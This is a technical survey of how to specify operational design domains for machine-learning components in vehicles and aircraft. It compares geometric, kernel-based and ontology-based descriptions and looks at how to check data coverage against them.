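Another option is to put a ball of radius *r* around every data point and admit a new point if it falls in any of them. This assumes that conditions close to a recorded one are acceptable, so everything depends on what counts as close. Take 75 data points, one at the centre of each small square of side 0.2 in the L:

| Radius | Area of the L wrongly excluded | Area outside the L wrongly admitted |
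|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.41 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.142 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1.63 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 3.65 |

The region first includes the point (1.4, 1.4) at a radius of about 0.51, and by then its area is more than twice that of the L.

The best radius depends on how far apart the data points are. With only three points, at the centres of the three unit squares, the balls need a radius of 0.71 to cover the L, and they wrongly include an area of 1.14 outside it. Spacing the points five times more closely cuts this error to a fifth, or 0.23. That takes 25 times as many points in two dimensions, and would take 78,125 times as many in seven, the number of variables in the ACAS Xu tables.

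*A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2021) prefers alpha shapes to balls because balls include too much space when data are sparse. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches* (2022) gives each ball its own radius, the distance from its centre to the *k*-th nearest data point. The balls then adapt to the spacing of the data, but a stray point far from all the others gets the largest ball.

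A computer can also estimate how densely the data lie at each location and admit a new point if the density there is above a cut-off. A common estimate places a small bell-shaped bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. *Bridging Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Statistical Estimation via Constrained Matrix Convex Generators* (2026) defines a *highest density region* as the set of points where the density exceeds a cut-off τ, with τ as high as possible while the set still contains a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. No smaller region contains the same share, and a highest density region can have dents or come in several pieces.

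The width of the bumps matters as much as the cut-off. Suppose plentiful data lie evenly across the L. The bumps blur its edges, so the estimate at each of the five outward-pointing corners is only about 25% of the true density inside. At (1.4, 1.4), the estimate is about 4.5% of that density if the bumps have a standard deviation of 0.2, and 27% if it is 0.4. A cut-off of 10% keeps the corners and excludes the bad point with the narrower bumps, but no cut-off can do both with the wider ones, because any value high enough to exclude (1.4, 1.4) also excludes all five corners.

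A density cut-off excludes rare inputs even when they are valid. A region with 95% coverage leaves out the rarest 5% of valid inputs by construction, and these may matter most for safety. If one pedestrian image in 10,000 contains a wheelchair user, the region could exclude every such image and still meet its coverage target.

### Building an operational design domain from kernels

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) presents a density-like description for operational design domains (ODDs). Experts usually write an ODD by hand early in a project, but here a program derives it from records of conditions that people have already labelled as inside the domain. The program sets some of these records aside for later and merges any that are too close together for the recording equipment to tell apart. The remaining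 records are the *anchor points*.

Each anchor point has a *local affinity*, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports a new point *x*:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − aᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ)

Here *aᵢₖ* is the anchor's value on variable *k*, and *vᵢₖ* is the square of the width of its bump, or *kernel*, along that variable. The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The program calculates the widths from the data, up to a maximum of √(ln *N*) times the median distance between neighbouring anchors, or about 2.6 times that distance for 1,000 anchors. If an anchor's nearest neighbour is three median distances away along some variable, its kernel is about 22% of the maximum width along that variable. Isolated points therefore get the smallest kernels, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule for balls gives them the largest. Smaller kernels are more cautious, since a lone record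 is poor evidence about the empty space around it.

The program then combines the local affinities into a total:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

This formula also gives the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. Two affinities of 0.4 give 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so with a threshold of 0.5, two neighbours can together admit a point that neither admits alone. In the L, suppose there are anchors at (0.9, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.9) with kernels 0.37 wide. Each has an affinity of 0.4 for (1.4, 1.4), so together they wrongly admit that point, as the hull does. The program merges records because a second copy of one anchor would also raise 0.4 to 0.64 without adding information.

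If the engineer also has records from conditions known to be outside the domain, the program makes sure the region excludes them. The engineer sets a limit on the total affinity at these points, below the threshold for membership. The program finds the outside point with the highest total, picks the kernel that contributes most to it, multiplies that kernel's squared widths by a fixed factor below 1, and repeats until the total at every outside point is under the limit. With a factor of ½, each shrinking squares the kernel's affinity at the outside point. If the engineer marks (1.4, 1.4) as outside and sets a limit of 0.1, the total there falls from 0.64 to 0.50, 0.29, 0.18 and then 0.05, and the program stops. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, because after a limited number of shrinkings a kernel contributes too little for the program to pick it again.

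Shrinking a kernel can also exclude points that should be in the region. Halving the widths of the two kernels in the example lowered the affinity of the anchor at (0.9, 1.4) for the point (0.6, 1.4), which is inside the L, from 0.72 to 0.27. Whether the region still contains that point depends on the other anchors nearby.

The last step is to choose the threshold using the records set aside at the start. The engineer decides what share of proper inputs the region may wrongly exclude. If the share is 10% and there are 999 held-out records, the program sets the threshold at the 100th lowest of their scores. If the next proper input comes from the same source in the same way as those records, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10%. A smaller share requires more held-out records, at least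 99 for 1% and at least 999,999 for one in a million.

### Tests on shapes and aircraft encounters

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on five artificial domains where they knew the right answer, with 1,000 anchors in each. Four had two variables and were shaped like a square with a corner cut off, a ring, a pair of separate discs and a banana. The fifth had five variables. They compared the method with the convex hull and five other alternatives. Three of these are density methods or close to one: a kernel density estimate, a mixture of a few bell-shaped clusters, and the distance to nearby data points. The other two are a one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around most of the data, and an isolation forest, which scores points by how few random cuts separate them from the rest.

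The scores below summarise precision and recall over all possible thresholds. *Precision* is the share of admitted points that belong, and *recall* is the share of belonging points that the region admits. A perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Cut square | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of clusters | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
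| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Kernel-based ODD | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Distance to nearby points | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
| Isolation forest | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.675 |

The hull is clearly a poor description of shapes with dents or gaps, but the case for the kernels over other density methods is much weaker. The mixture of clusters did better than the kernels on all five domains, and distance to nearby points almost exactly matched them. Christensen and colleagues stress that their method gives the same result whatever order the data come in and that it handles known outside points. They do not claim that it estimates density better. Distance to nearby points does not depend on the order of the data either, and an engineer could calibrate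 its threshold in the same way, so the distinctive part of their method is its guarantee that known outside points are excluded.

A single score can also fail to show where a region is wrong. On the ring, the area of overlap between region and domain, divided by the area of their union, was 0.892 for the kernels at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.898 for the hull. The hull scored higher even though it fills in the hole, because the hole is only a sixteenth of the full disc. But the points it wrongly admitted were on average 0.358 from the true boundary, compared with 0.144 for the kernels. In the five-variable domain, the same threshold of 0.5 admitted 86% of the test points that lay outside, so calibrating the threshold is essential there.

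For the real-world test, Christensen and colleagues used states from earlier work on the simplified collision-avoidance systems, with 622,110 anchors for climbs and descents (VCAS) and 385,925 for turns (HCAS). They compared the resulting regions with the systems' written domains. Precision stayed above 99% at every threshold, compared with 79% for VCAS and 74% for HCAS when every test point was admitted. Recall was much lower. At the threshold meant to lose at most 10% of proper inputs, it was 59% for VCAS and 46% for HCAS.

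The calibration was still valid, but its guarantee covers new records from the same source as the old ones, and large parts of the written domains contained none of those records. More data of the same kind would hardly have helped, since at the lowest threshold 5,000 randomly chosen VCAS anchors gave the same recall, about 63%, as all 622,110.

The test also provides little evidence about complicated shapes, because both written domains are boxes, with a range for each variable and no limits on combinations. A bounding box around the data might have recovered them better if the records reached the limits, but Christensen and colleagues did not report one. Their distance measure is also flawed for turns, because it treats bearings of −179° and 179° as far apart although they differ by two degrees.

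In a further experiment, the researchers created a gap by marking as outside all VCAS states within 300 ft of the intruder's altitude and 8 seconds or less from the closest approach. The hull of the other data still included 54.7% of held-out points from this gap. The kernels included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% once the program had used other points from the gap as known outside points.

### What the convergence proof assumes

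Christensen and colleagues also prove that the total volume of wrongly admitted and wrongly excluded points shrinks to zero as the number of anchors grows. The proof assumes that the true domain has at least two variables, a finite size and a reasonably regular boundary, and that the anchors are independent and spread evenly over it. The kernels must also become narrower as data accumulate, and the method's formula for their widths ensures this. When the researchers kept the widths fixed, the region spread outwards as they added anchors. On a domain 10 units wide, its furthest wrongly admitted point went from 1.0 to 3.4 units outside the boundary. With the calibrated widths, this distance shrank to 0.1.

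Flight records do not meet the assumption about sampling, because successive states in one encounter depend heavily on each other and aircraft spend far more time in some conditions than in others. The proof also assumes that the threshold is fixed in advance, but the program calculates it from data. Nor does the proof cover the shrinking of kernels around known outside points. The proof is a good reason to think the method is sound in principle, but it gives no error bound for a particular dataset.

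### Why the hull empties in high dimensions

All of these domains have at most seven variables, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) studied how often a new point lies in the convex hull of a dataset. They took a few pixels from the centre of each image in three standard collections, then gradually added more. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially with the number of pixels, and was negligible long before the full image was included.

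The result was the same with the internal numbers of ResNet-18 in place of pixels. ResNet-18 is a trained image network that describes each picture with 512 such numbers. With ten of them, chosen at random, between 90% and 95% of test images were in the hull, depending on the collection. With 20, the share was 21% to 52%, and with 30 it was at most 14%.

This happens because a point is outside the hull if it lies further than every data point in even one direction, and a space with more dimensions has many more directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains this by volume, most of which lies near the boundary in high dimensions. The outer 5% on each side makes up 19% of a square's area, but 99.997% of the volume of a 100-dimensional cube, so nearly every new point is near the edge, where the hull of a finite sample does not reach.

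The bounding box has the opposite problem. It contains every combination of values within each variable's observed range, including combinations that could never occur. With 1,000 data points and 100 independent variables, a new point from the same source lies inside the box unless it sets a new minimum or maximum on some variable. The probability that it lies inside is (1 − 2/1001)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

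Computing the hull is difficult too. According to *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017), constructing the hull of *n* points in *d* dimensions takes about *n* to the power *d*/2 operations, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 points and 20 variables. An engineer can avoid this by testing one new point at a time, since checking whether a point is a weighted average of the data points is a linear programming problem that computers solve routinely. But this faster test doesn't help if almost every proper input falls outside the hull.

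Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull does not reliably predict how well a network will perform. Networks classify test images accurately even though nearly all of those images lie outside the hull. An engineer who used the hull in pixel space as the system's domain would have to reject almost all the images it classifies well.

### A space with fewer dimensions

Realistic images are generally thought to occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The *manifold hypothesis* states that they lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than that space. An engineer who could find coordinates on the surface could use them to describe the region that realistic images occupy.

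Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) defended this reply with an experiment in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer using an *autoencoder*, a second network that reduces data to a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in this smaller space most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

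His result is consistent with the figures from ResNet-18, where most images were also in the hull when the space had only ten dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification still takes significant extrapolation beyond the hull in 64 dimensions, which fits the same pattern. The disagreement is about which space to use. Balestriero and colleagues show that a curve with a single underlying dimension can bend through so many other dimensions that new points on it fall outside the hull of old ones. An autoencoder can straighten the curve, and Bonnasse-Gahot considers the straightened version the right space to use.

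Straightening can also make points outside the hull appear to be inside it. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but many appeared to be surrounded by others in the drawings. Bonnasse-Gahot checked that the compressed numbers preserve accuracy, which gives some protection against this error, but he used ordinary test images, and a domain description has to work on unfamiliar ones.

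He also found that, even in the small space, whether the network classified a test image correctly was more strongly related to the image's closeness to training images than to its membership in the hull. If that holds more widely, it favours balls, kernels and densities over hulls.

A learned manifold gives a membership test of its own. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, used a variational autoencoder, which training pushes to give typical inputs codes that follow a bell curve around zero. If the code of an input consists of κ numbers *z*₁ to *z*_κ, its score is

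exp(−(z₁² + … + z_κ²) / 2κ)

The score is 1 when the code is at the centre and falls as the code moves away. A cut-off turns the score into a rule. Byun and Rayadurgam proposed the score to flag unusual inputs during operation.

This test assumes that unfamiliar inputs get unusual codes. The score depends only on the code, so an unfamiliar image with an ordinary code would score well. For example, an autoencoder trained on street scenes without wheelchair users might give a wheelchair user nearly the same code as a cyclist. Comparing the reconstructed image with the original would catch the cases where the reconstruction is visibly wrong.

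The lower-dimensional space brings the problems of machine learning into the specification. The autoencoder has its own training data, and two runs with different random seeds may arrange the same inputs differently. Somebody has to choose the number of dimensions, and Byun and Rayadurgam say their choice of eight in one experiment was arbitrary. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that inputs with different meanings can end up close together in a network's internal space, and similar inputs far apart. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison because a learned detector would need its own assurance, including its own ODD.

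For a system with only a few physical measurements, it is better to define the region in the original variables, which people can read and check. Images may require a learned space, but that space has to be tested as a separate component.

### Checking the region and the data behind it

An engineer can test any geometric description by measuring what fraction of held-out records fall inside the region. The test also needs points that should fall outside, because a region that admitted every possible input would score 100%. The kernel method is guaranteed to reject the outside points used to fit it, and a separate set of outside points can show how well it rejects others. There is no guarantee that it will reject an unsafe condition that nobody recorded.

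Neither check establishes that the data represent the intended domain, as Christensen and colleagues state. Any unsafe conditions in the records that nobody has labelled as unsafe become part of the described domain, which also omits valid conditions that nobody recorded. Held-out records from the same source will not reveal either fault. In the aviation test, the researchers noticed the missing parts of the domain only because they had a written definition of it to compare with.

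The region also does not directly describe how the system behaves inside it. Sahigara and colleagues compared a model's prediction error for test chemicals inside and outside the region. If the region separates reliable from unreliable predictions, the errors should be larger outside. This check can expose a badly drawn region, but it compares averages, so it could miss a small group of inputs inside the region on which the model fails. The VCAS networks in the Safety Nets work gave the wrong advisory at about 2% of their grid points, and a region drawn around that grid would contain all of those points.

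## Operational design domains written as taxonomies and ontologies

Christensen and colleagues could identify which conditions were missing from their flight records because the operational design domain was already written down. A written domain lists the relevant conditions and the acceptable values for each. Testers use it to choose test cases, and the finished system checks its surroundings against it to decide when to stop or hand back control.

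Operational design domains (ODDs) come from work on self-driving cars. SAE International, an engineering society, defines an ODD in its standard J3016 as the conditions in which an automated driving system "is specifically designed to function". The definition mentions environment, geography, time of day, traffic and the road, and its wording is the same in the 2018 and 2021 editions. It doesn't give a full list of conditions or a way to write one, and later standards have mostly tried to fill those gaps.

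*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), written for the British Standards Institution as PAS 1883, sorts conditions into scenery (fixed things such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (weather and atmosphere) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself), with a tree of more detailed attributes under each. A PAS is a specification produced quickly to meet an industry's need and does not have the standing of a British Standard. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) also sets requirements for the format of an ODD but does not cover how to test or monitor the attributes. Its first edition was still current in August 2026.

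ASAM, a body that writes data standards for the car industry, wanted ODDs that computers could read. Its concept paper led to a standards project, which Khastgir proposed and ASAM started in August 2022. ASAM (2025) released the result, OpenODD 1.0.0, in April 2025. Engineers can write the same ODD as a spreadsheet, as plain text or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and translate between them. They can also choose their own taxonomy. Volkswagen uses OpenODD for its self-driving vans, but one of its engineers said in March 2026 that the industry was still not always clear about the words "ODD" and "taxonomy" (Iggulden, 2026, *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026*).

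In aviation, according to Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, EASA asks in its draft guidance for an operational domain for the whole system and a separate operational design domain (ODD) for each "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the trained model. Developers also use this ODD to select and prepare the training data. EASA has not prescribed a format for the ODD, so Werner adapted the tables of ISO 34503 and applied them to the collision-avoidance systems VCAS and HCAS.

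### The world and the part a system is designed for

Some of the confusion over terms comes from using one name for the world and for the part of it that a system can handle. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, separates them mathematically. Each attribute of the surroundings has a set of possible values, *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on. The *operational domain* (OD) is every combination of them:

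OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

If the attributes are the type of road (motorway, regional or rural) and whether a pedestrian is present (yes or no), the OD has six members. The ODD is the subset that satisfies a written specification, such as "on motorways, with no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h". Once speed is included, the ODD has infinitely many members, but three short statements are still enough to specify it intensionally.

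The attribute values at the vehicle's present time and place form its *current operational domain*, and monitoring means checking whether they satisfy the specification. Shakeri, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), concludes that "ODD taxonomy" is a misnomer. A taxonomy such as the one in ISO 34503 describes attributes of the world, which are the same for every vehicle, but an operational design domain (ODD) can change whenever an engineer replaces a sensor.

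In Shakeri's notation, each basic statement compares one attribute with a fixed value, and engineers combine statements using "not" and "and". He leaves conditional statements to future work, though "not" and "and" can already express them. For example, "If it is raining, the speed is at most 40 mph" means the same as "not (it is raining and not (the speed is at most 40 mph))". The notation cannot compare two attributes with each other, so it cannot express many physical limits.

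### One small domain written three ways

Imagine a delivery drone that checks the ground with a camera before it lands. The least formal useful description of its domain is a list of parameters with their ranges:

- visibility from 50 to 2,000 m
- landing speed from 0 to 20 m/s
- surface of grass or tarmac

This list allows a landing at 18 m/s in 60 m of visibility, when the drone would cover everything it can see in just over three seconds. Suppose it needs ten seconds to notice an obstacle and stop. The engineer can then keep the ranges and add a constraint between two of them:

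speed in m/s ≤ visibility in m ÷ 10

At 60 m of visibility, the limit is now 6 m/s. The constraint removes less than 3% of the speed and visibility combinations that the ranges allow, but these are the ones in which the drone could hit something it had not detected in time.

An *ontology*, in the sense used in knowledge representation, also says what kinds of things there are and how they relate. Engineers often write one in a *description logic*, a formal language designed so that a program can work out what follows from a set of statements. The classes here include Landing, Surface, Grass, Tarmac and Water. The relation "onto" links a landing to its surface. The *axioms*, or basic statements, could include these:

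- Grass ⊑ Surface (all grass is a surface, and likewise tarmac and water)
- Grass ⊓ Water ⊑ ⊥ (nothing is both grass and water, and likewise for the other pairs)
- Landing ⊑ ∃onto.Surface (every landing is onto some surface)
- Permitted ≡ Landing ⊓ ∃onto.(Grass ⊔ Tarmac) ⊓ SafeSpeed (a landing is permitted exactly when it is onto grass or tarmac at a safe speed)

Further axioms limit each landing to one surface, one visibility and one speed. Defining SafeSpeed is clumsier in the ontology than in the formula, because standard description-logic programs can compare a number with a fixed limit but not with another number. The engineer therefore has to use bands, for example up to 5 m/s in visibility of 50 to 100 m, up to 10 m/s from 100 to 200 m, and up to 20 m/s beyond that. These bands rule out 12 m/s at 150 m, which the formula allows.

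The word "ontology" sometimes means less than this. In some work on ODDs it refers only to the constraints between parameters, like the drone's speed rule. ASAM's concept paper uses it interchangeably with "taxonomy", for the tree of attributes an engineer chooses from. So a computer can't necessarily reason about an ODD that "has an ontology".

### What a program can check

A *reasoner* is a program that derives the consequences of an ontology's axioms, and it can be used to find contradictions. Suppose an ontology states that every permitted landing has visibility of at least 50 m, and a colleague adds that emergency landings are permitted and always take place in visibility below 50 m. The reasoner will prove that no emergency landing can exist.

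Published ODDs contain mistakes that this kind of check could catch. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes the domain of a self-parking car. Its medium speeds run from 31 to 60 km/h inclusive and its high speeds begin at 60, so 60 km/h falls in both categories. The paper also gives limits that a program learned from simulations. One rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h under certain conditions of light, fog and sun. Another admits speeds above 56.64 km/h under the same conditions if rain is at or below 1.84, so a car travelling at 60 km/h in that weather would be both inside and outside the domain.

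A reasoner can also infer membership that nobody stated. If the engineer adds that a football pitch is a kind of grass, the reasoner classifies a landing on one at 8 m/s in 150 m of visibility as Permitted, even though the term "football pitch" does not appear in that class's definition.

These checks cover only what the axioms express. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance wrote their ODD in description logic and used software that checks consistency automatically. In their printed example, though, the limit for heavy rain is the text "≥ 0.77" attached to a category. A reasoner could not infer from that alone that rain at 1 cm an hour is heavy, because it has no numbers to compare.

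Simpler tools can do some of this checking. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote the ISO 34503 taxonomy as a template in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. The template gives each attribute a type, a permitted range and sometimes a default. For instance, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2, and the speed limit between 0 and 30. When the researchers entered a speed limit of 31, Pkl did not produce the file and reported the line containing the violated constraint.

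The template gives no default for the direction of travel, so anyone writing an ODD from it has to choose left-hand or right-hand traffic. A description-logic reasoner does not require that choice and treats the missing value as unknown.

### Unknown is not false

Suppose the drone's log records a landing at 8 m/s in 150 m of visibility but doesn't record the surface. An ordinary database makes the *closed-world assumption*, that anything it does not contain is false. A search for landings on grass or tarmac would therefore omit this one, as if it had taken place on some other surface.

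Description logic makes the *open-world assumption*, under which a statement is unknown if the axioms and recorded facts neither prove nor refute it. The axioms imply that the landing had a surface but not which one, so the reasoner cannot determine whether the landing was permitted.

A reasoner may be unable to prove either that a drone is inside its domain or that it is outside. If the drone aborts only when the reasoner proves it is outside, it will land on a surface it cannot identify, which might be water. If it lands only when the reasoner proves it is inside, it will abort instead. The second policy is safer, but it lets one faulty sensor prevent a landing at a suitable site. ASAM's concept paper requires every situation to count as either in or out, so someone has to decide how to treat the unknown cases.

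The open-world assumption matters most when the domain requires something to be absent, as in Shakeri's example, which allows no pedestrians. In a closed-world system, a camera that detects nobody is enough to establish that nobody is there. Under the open-world assumption, the system needs positive evidence of absence, such as a report that its sensors covered the whole road and detected nobody. The reliability of that report depends on the detector.

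An ontology may also fail to enforce complete records. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance write that two of their axioms ensure that every class in the ODD has an attribute. But the axioms imply only that anything with an attribute is an ODD class and that whatever it has is an ODD attribute, so a class with no attributes satisfies both. Even an axiom requiring every class to have an attribute would not expose a gap, because the reasoner would infer that the attribute exists but has not been recorded. To find missing values, an engineer has to search for blanks directly or use a closed-world tool such as the Pkl template.

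A separate problem is how to treat conditions that a specification does not mention. A *permissive* ODD allows everything in the taxonomy that it does not exclude, while a *restrictive* one allows only what it includes. Shakeri's basic assumption is the permissive reading, while Skoglund and colleagues chose the restrictive one. ASAM's concept paper lets engineers mix them, but points out that a permissive ODD that does not mention lane width implies that the vehicle can cope with lanes of 1.5 m. The restrictive reading seems the better default for a safety document, since an oversight then makes the domain too small.

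### A flight envelope and the data it sorts

Aviation engineers specified operating conditions long before machine learning. A *flight envelope* gives the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work properly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses a flight envelope to show how a written domain can classify the data that a trained component will receive. The paper contributes to a process standard that SAE and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, are writing together.

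In their example, designers assign the take-off part of the envelope to a constituent that contains a trained model. The constituent's ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft above it. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the model's own ODD starts at 0 ft. The categories below apply to the model.

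| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain, and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits, within the intended use | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits, outside the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
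| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Apparently inside, because of an error in handling the data | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside on the listed parameters, but outside on one that nobody listed | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than the training data |

(The formal definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its limit, which would include every edge case, but the worked examples all have two.)

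The corner case is infeasible because no runway is 15,000 ft above sea level, so an aircraft can't be standing on one at that altitude. The allowed region is therefore a pentagon, which neither a list of ranges nor a bounding box can describe.

The categories also depend on which part of the system an engineer is considering. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent that contains it. The constituent must accept that input and keep it from the model, for example by passing it to conventional software.

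### When is rain light?

An ODD that allows "light rain" is unusable until someone specifies how to measure light rain. This is an instance of the grounding problem that engineers can partly solve. ASAM's concept paper separates measurement from categorization. A MEASURE statement gives an attribute a data type and a unit, such as millimetres per hour for rainfall. A DETERMINE statement then turns measurements into a category. In the paper's example, rain is heavy when it falls at more than 5 mm/h in drops more than 1 mm across.

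Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use different thresholds and ignore drop size. They call rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate from 2.5 to 7.7 mm/h and heavy above that. Rain falling at 6 mm/h in 2 mm drops is moderate by their definition but heavy in the other document. Their light category also starts at zero, so a dry day counts as light rain. This does no harm if the car may drive in both conditions, but the test drives counted as "light rain" could all have been dry.

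Even a threshold with a unit can be ambiguous. If a cloudburst of 40 mm/h lasts three minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly total is 2 mm, which is light rain on the second scale, even though the camera had to work in the cloudburst. A measuring rule therefore needs an averaging period and a place to measure, as well as a number. The vehicle must also be able to apply the rule. Shakeri notes that techniques for measuring the operational domain are largely unstandardised, and that a car may have no sensor for some attributes, such as smoke in the air.

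The lane widths in the Pkl template are similarly underspecified. The finished file gives the lane dimension as 2.8, with no unit and no indication of whether this is a minimum or an exact width. Pkl can confirm that 2.8 is a number between 2.7 and 3.2, but a reader has to decide what it means.

### A condition nobody listed

A restrictive ODD excludes whatever its author left out, but only if the taxonomy includes a term for it. Suppose no attribute in the drone's taxonomy describes smoke. On a smoky day with good visibility and a grass surface, every attribute in the taxonomy has an acceptable value. The drone is therefore inside its domain under both the permissive and the restrictive reading, even if smoke particles would clog its motors.

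Kaakai and colleagues' novelty data arise when the operational design domain omits a parameter that matters. In their example, the envelope has two parameters, neither of which is temperature, and the model's training data came from one climate. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in a warmer climate, and the model can respond as though the aircraft were in a different situation. Monitoring the inputs doesn't help, because the system can't recognise an unusual temperature unless temperature is one of the parameters.

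ASAM's concept paper accepts that a list of attributes is never exhaustive and defines completeness relative to a chosen reference. An ODD is complete if it includes a decision on every attribute in the underlying taxonomy. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), a comparison of such references by the French transport ministry, found that they all describe road geometry but differ over whether visibility and traffic density help to define an ODD.

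To help analysts overlook fewer factors, the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* proposes a public master list of those that have turned out to matter, including terrain, weather, communications and local driving customs. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance instead work backwards from accidents. They start with what the parking system must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and ask which conditions each ability depends on. They then take a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and trace the events that could cause it or follow from it. They identified rain, fog, the angle of the sun, the curvature of the road and the state of its surface. Unlike a master list, this method gives a reason for each attribute, but analysts can only trace causes they think of.

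### Safe apart, unsafe together

The drone could land at high speed or in low visibility, but not both at once. An engineer who can write only ranges has to rule out some acceptable landings to exclude this combination, either by banning landings in less than 200 m of visibility or by limiting every landing to 5 m/s. Khastgir's specification allows attributes to depend on one another. Its example is a vehicle limited to 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain.

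Finding out which rules are needed is harder than writing them, because 50 attributes form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Nobody will examine them all, and most don't interact. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used a program to look for interactions in simulated drives. It builds a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions that separates safe runs from unsafe ones. Each path through the tree becomes a rule that may combine several attributes. This step produced the contradictory speed limits described earlier, so the results need checking before anyone relies on them.

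### Consistent but wrong

When a reasoner finds an ontology consistent, it has proved that the axioms can all be true at once. This does not prove that the drone can land safely. If the drone needs 15 seconds to stop instead of ten, every speed limit in the ontology is too high, but the axioms are still consistent. Similarly, Pkl rejected a speed limit of 31 because the template set the maximum at 30, but it would have accepted 250 if someone had typed 300 in the template by mistake.

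One of the learned parking rules seems to have this kind of fault. At high speed in heavy rain, it admits fog values up to about 2,615 and excludes anything higher. If the value is visibility in metres, as it is elsewhere in the same work, the rule allows the car to drive fast in heavy rain when visibility is 2 km but not when it is 3 km. The rule doesn't contradict itself, but a person who knows about driving would suspect that the simulations contained too few runs in clear air.

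Deciding whether a domain is adequate is therefore validation, and it starts with people reading the document. Skoglund and colleagues convert their files into tree diagrams so that reviewers who don't program can check them. The Pkl code doesn't refer directly to the taxonomy in the standard, so someone must also confirm by hand that each attribute still has the standard's intended meaning.

Engineers can also test the boundary by running the system just inside and just outside each limit, in simulation or on a track. Failures inside a limit mean the domain is too broad. If the system works well some way outside, the limit may be stricter than necessary. However, a simulator only reproduces the effects built into it, so tests in a simulator that doesn't model smoke can't show whether smoke affects the system.

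Experience in service fills some of the gaps. In the take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 before they leave the take-off envelope. Their data would appear as outliers, which Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to analyse because the right response may be to extend the domain to Mach 0.5. Warm air would produce no outliers, because altitude and Mach number would both stay within their limits. The first sign of a problem might be an output outside its normal range, if the error were large enough. Kaakai and colleagues therefore put most of the effort into identifying the parameters thoroughly during development.

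## Measuring whether data cover a written operational design domain

An engineer can use a written domain as a checklist for data. The engineer divides the range of each parameter into intervals, called *bins*, and lists every combination of one bin per parameter. After crossing out the combinations that can't happen or that the domain excludes, the engineer counts how many of the rest contain at least one record. Those with no records still need data.

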